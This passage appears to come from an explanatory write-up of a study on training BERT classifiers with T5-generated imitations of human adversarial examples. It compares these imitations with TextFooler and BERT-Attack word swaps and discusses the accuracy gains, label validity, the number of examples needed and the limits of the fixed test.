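| TextFooler's word swaps | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack's word swaps | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Imitations steered towards the label | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitation raised accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Word swaps lowered it in round 2 and raised it by less than 2 points in round 3. This fits A2T's weak protection against other attacks on most datasets. Synthetic perturbations can sometimes help against human ones, as random deletions and insertions did for translation systems given real misspellings. Those edits resembled the way people misspell words, whereas swapping synonyms has little in common with writing a sentence to trick a model.

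The gains look less impressive when compared with chance accuracy, which is about 33% with three possible answers. BERT started at or below that level in the later rounds because the people writing the examples were trying to fool models like it. On hate speech, the steered imitations raised AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, from 0.77 to 0.79 in the last round. That increase is about the size of the standard error, and the unsteered imitations didn't help there.

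Neither valid labels nor a high success rate reliably showed which attacks would produce good training data. Sinha and colleagues judged that 78% of the steered imitations had the right label, compared with 51% of TextFooler's examples and 39% of the unsteered imitations. Yet the unsteered imitations helped far more than TextFooler's examples, even though TextFooler fooled the model most often. Sinha and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation for it.

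Writing such examples by hand is expensive, so it matters how many the method needs. When T5 had 1,024 human examples to imitate, accuracy in the later rounds reached about 36%. With 500 examples, accuracy was 30.8% in round 2, below the 32.5% that BERT had scored without any imitations. These counts include only the examples used to train T5. The classifier had already trained on all 16,900 examples from the first round, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 human examples are enough for the whole process.

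The later rounds are also a fixed test. People wrote the examples in them to fool other models, before the imitation-trained classifier existed, and Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the new classifier. Someone who could try sentences on it and see which ones fooled it might find weaknesses that the old examples miss.
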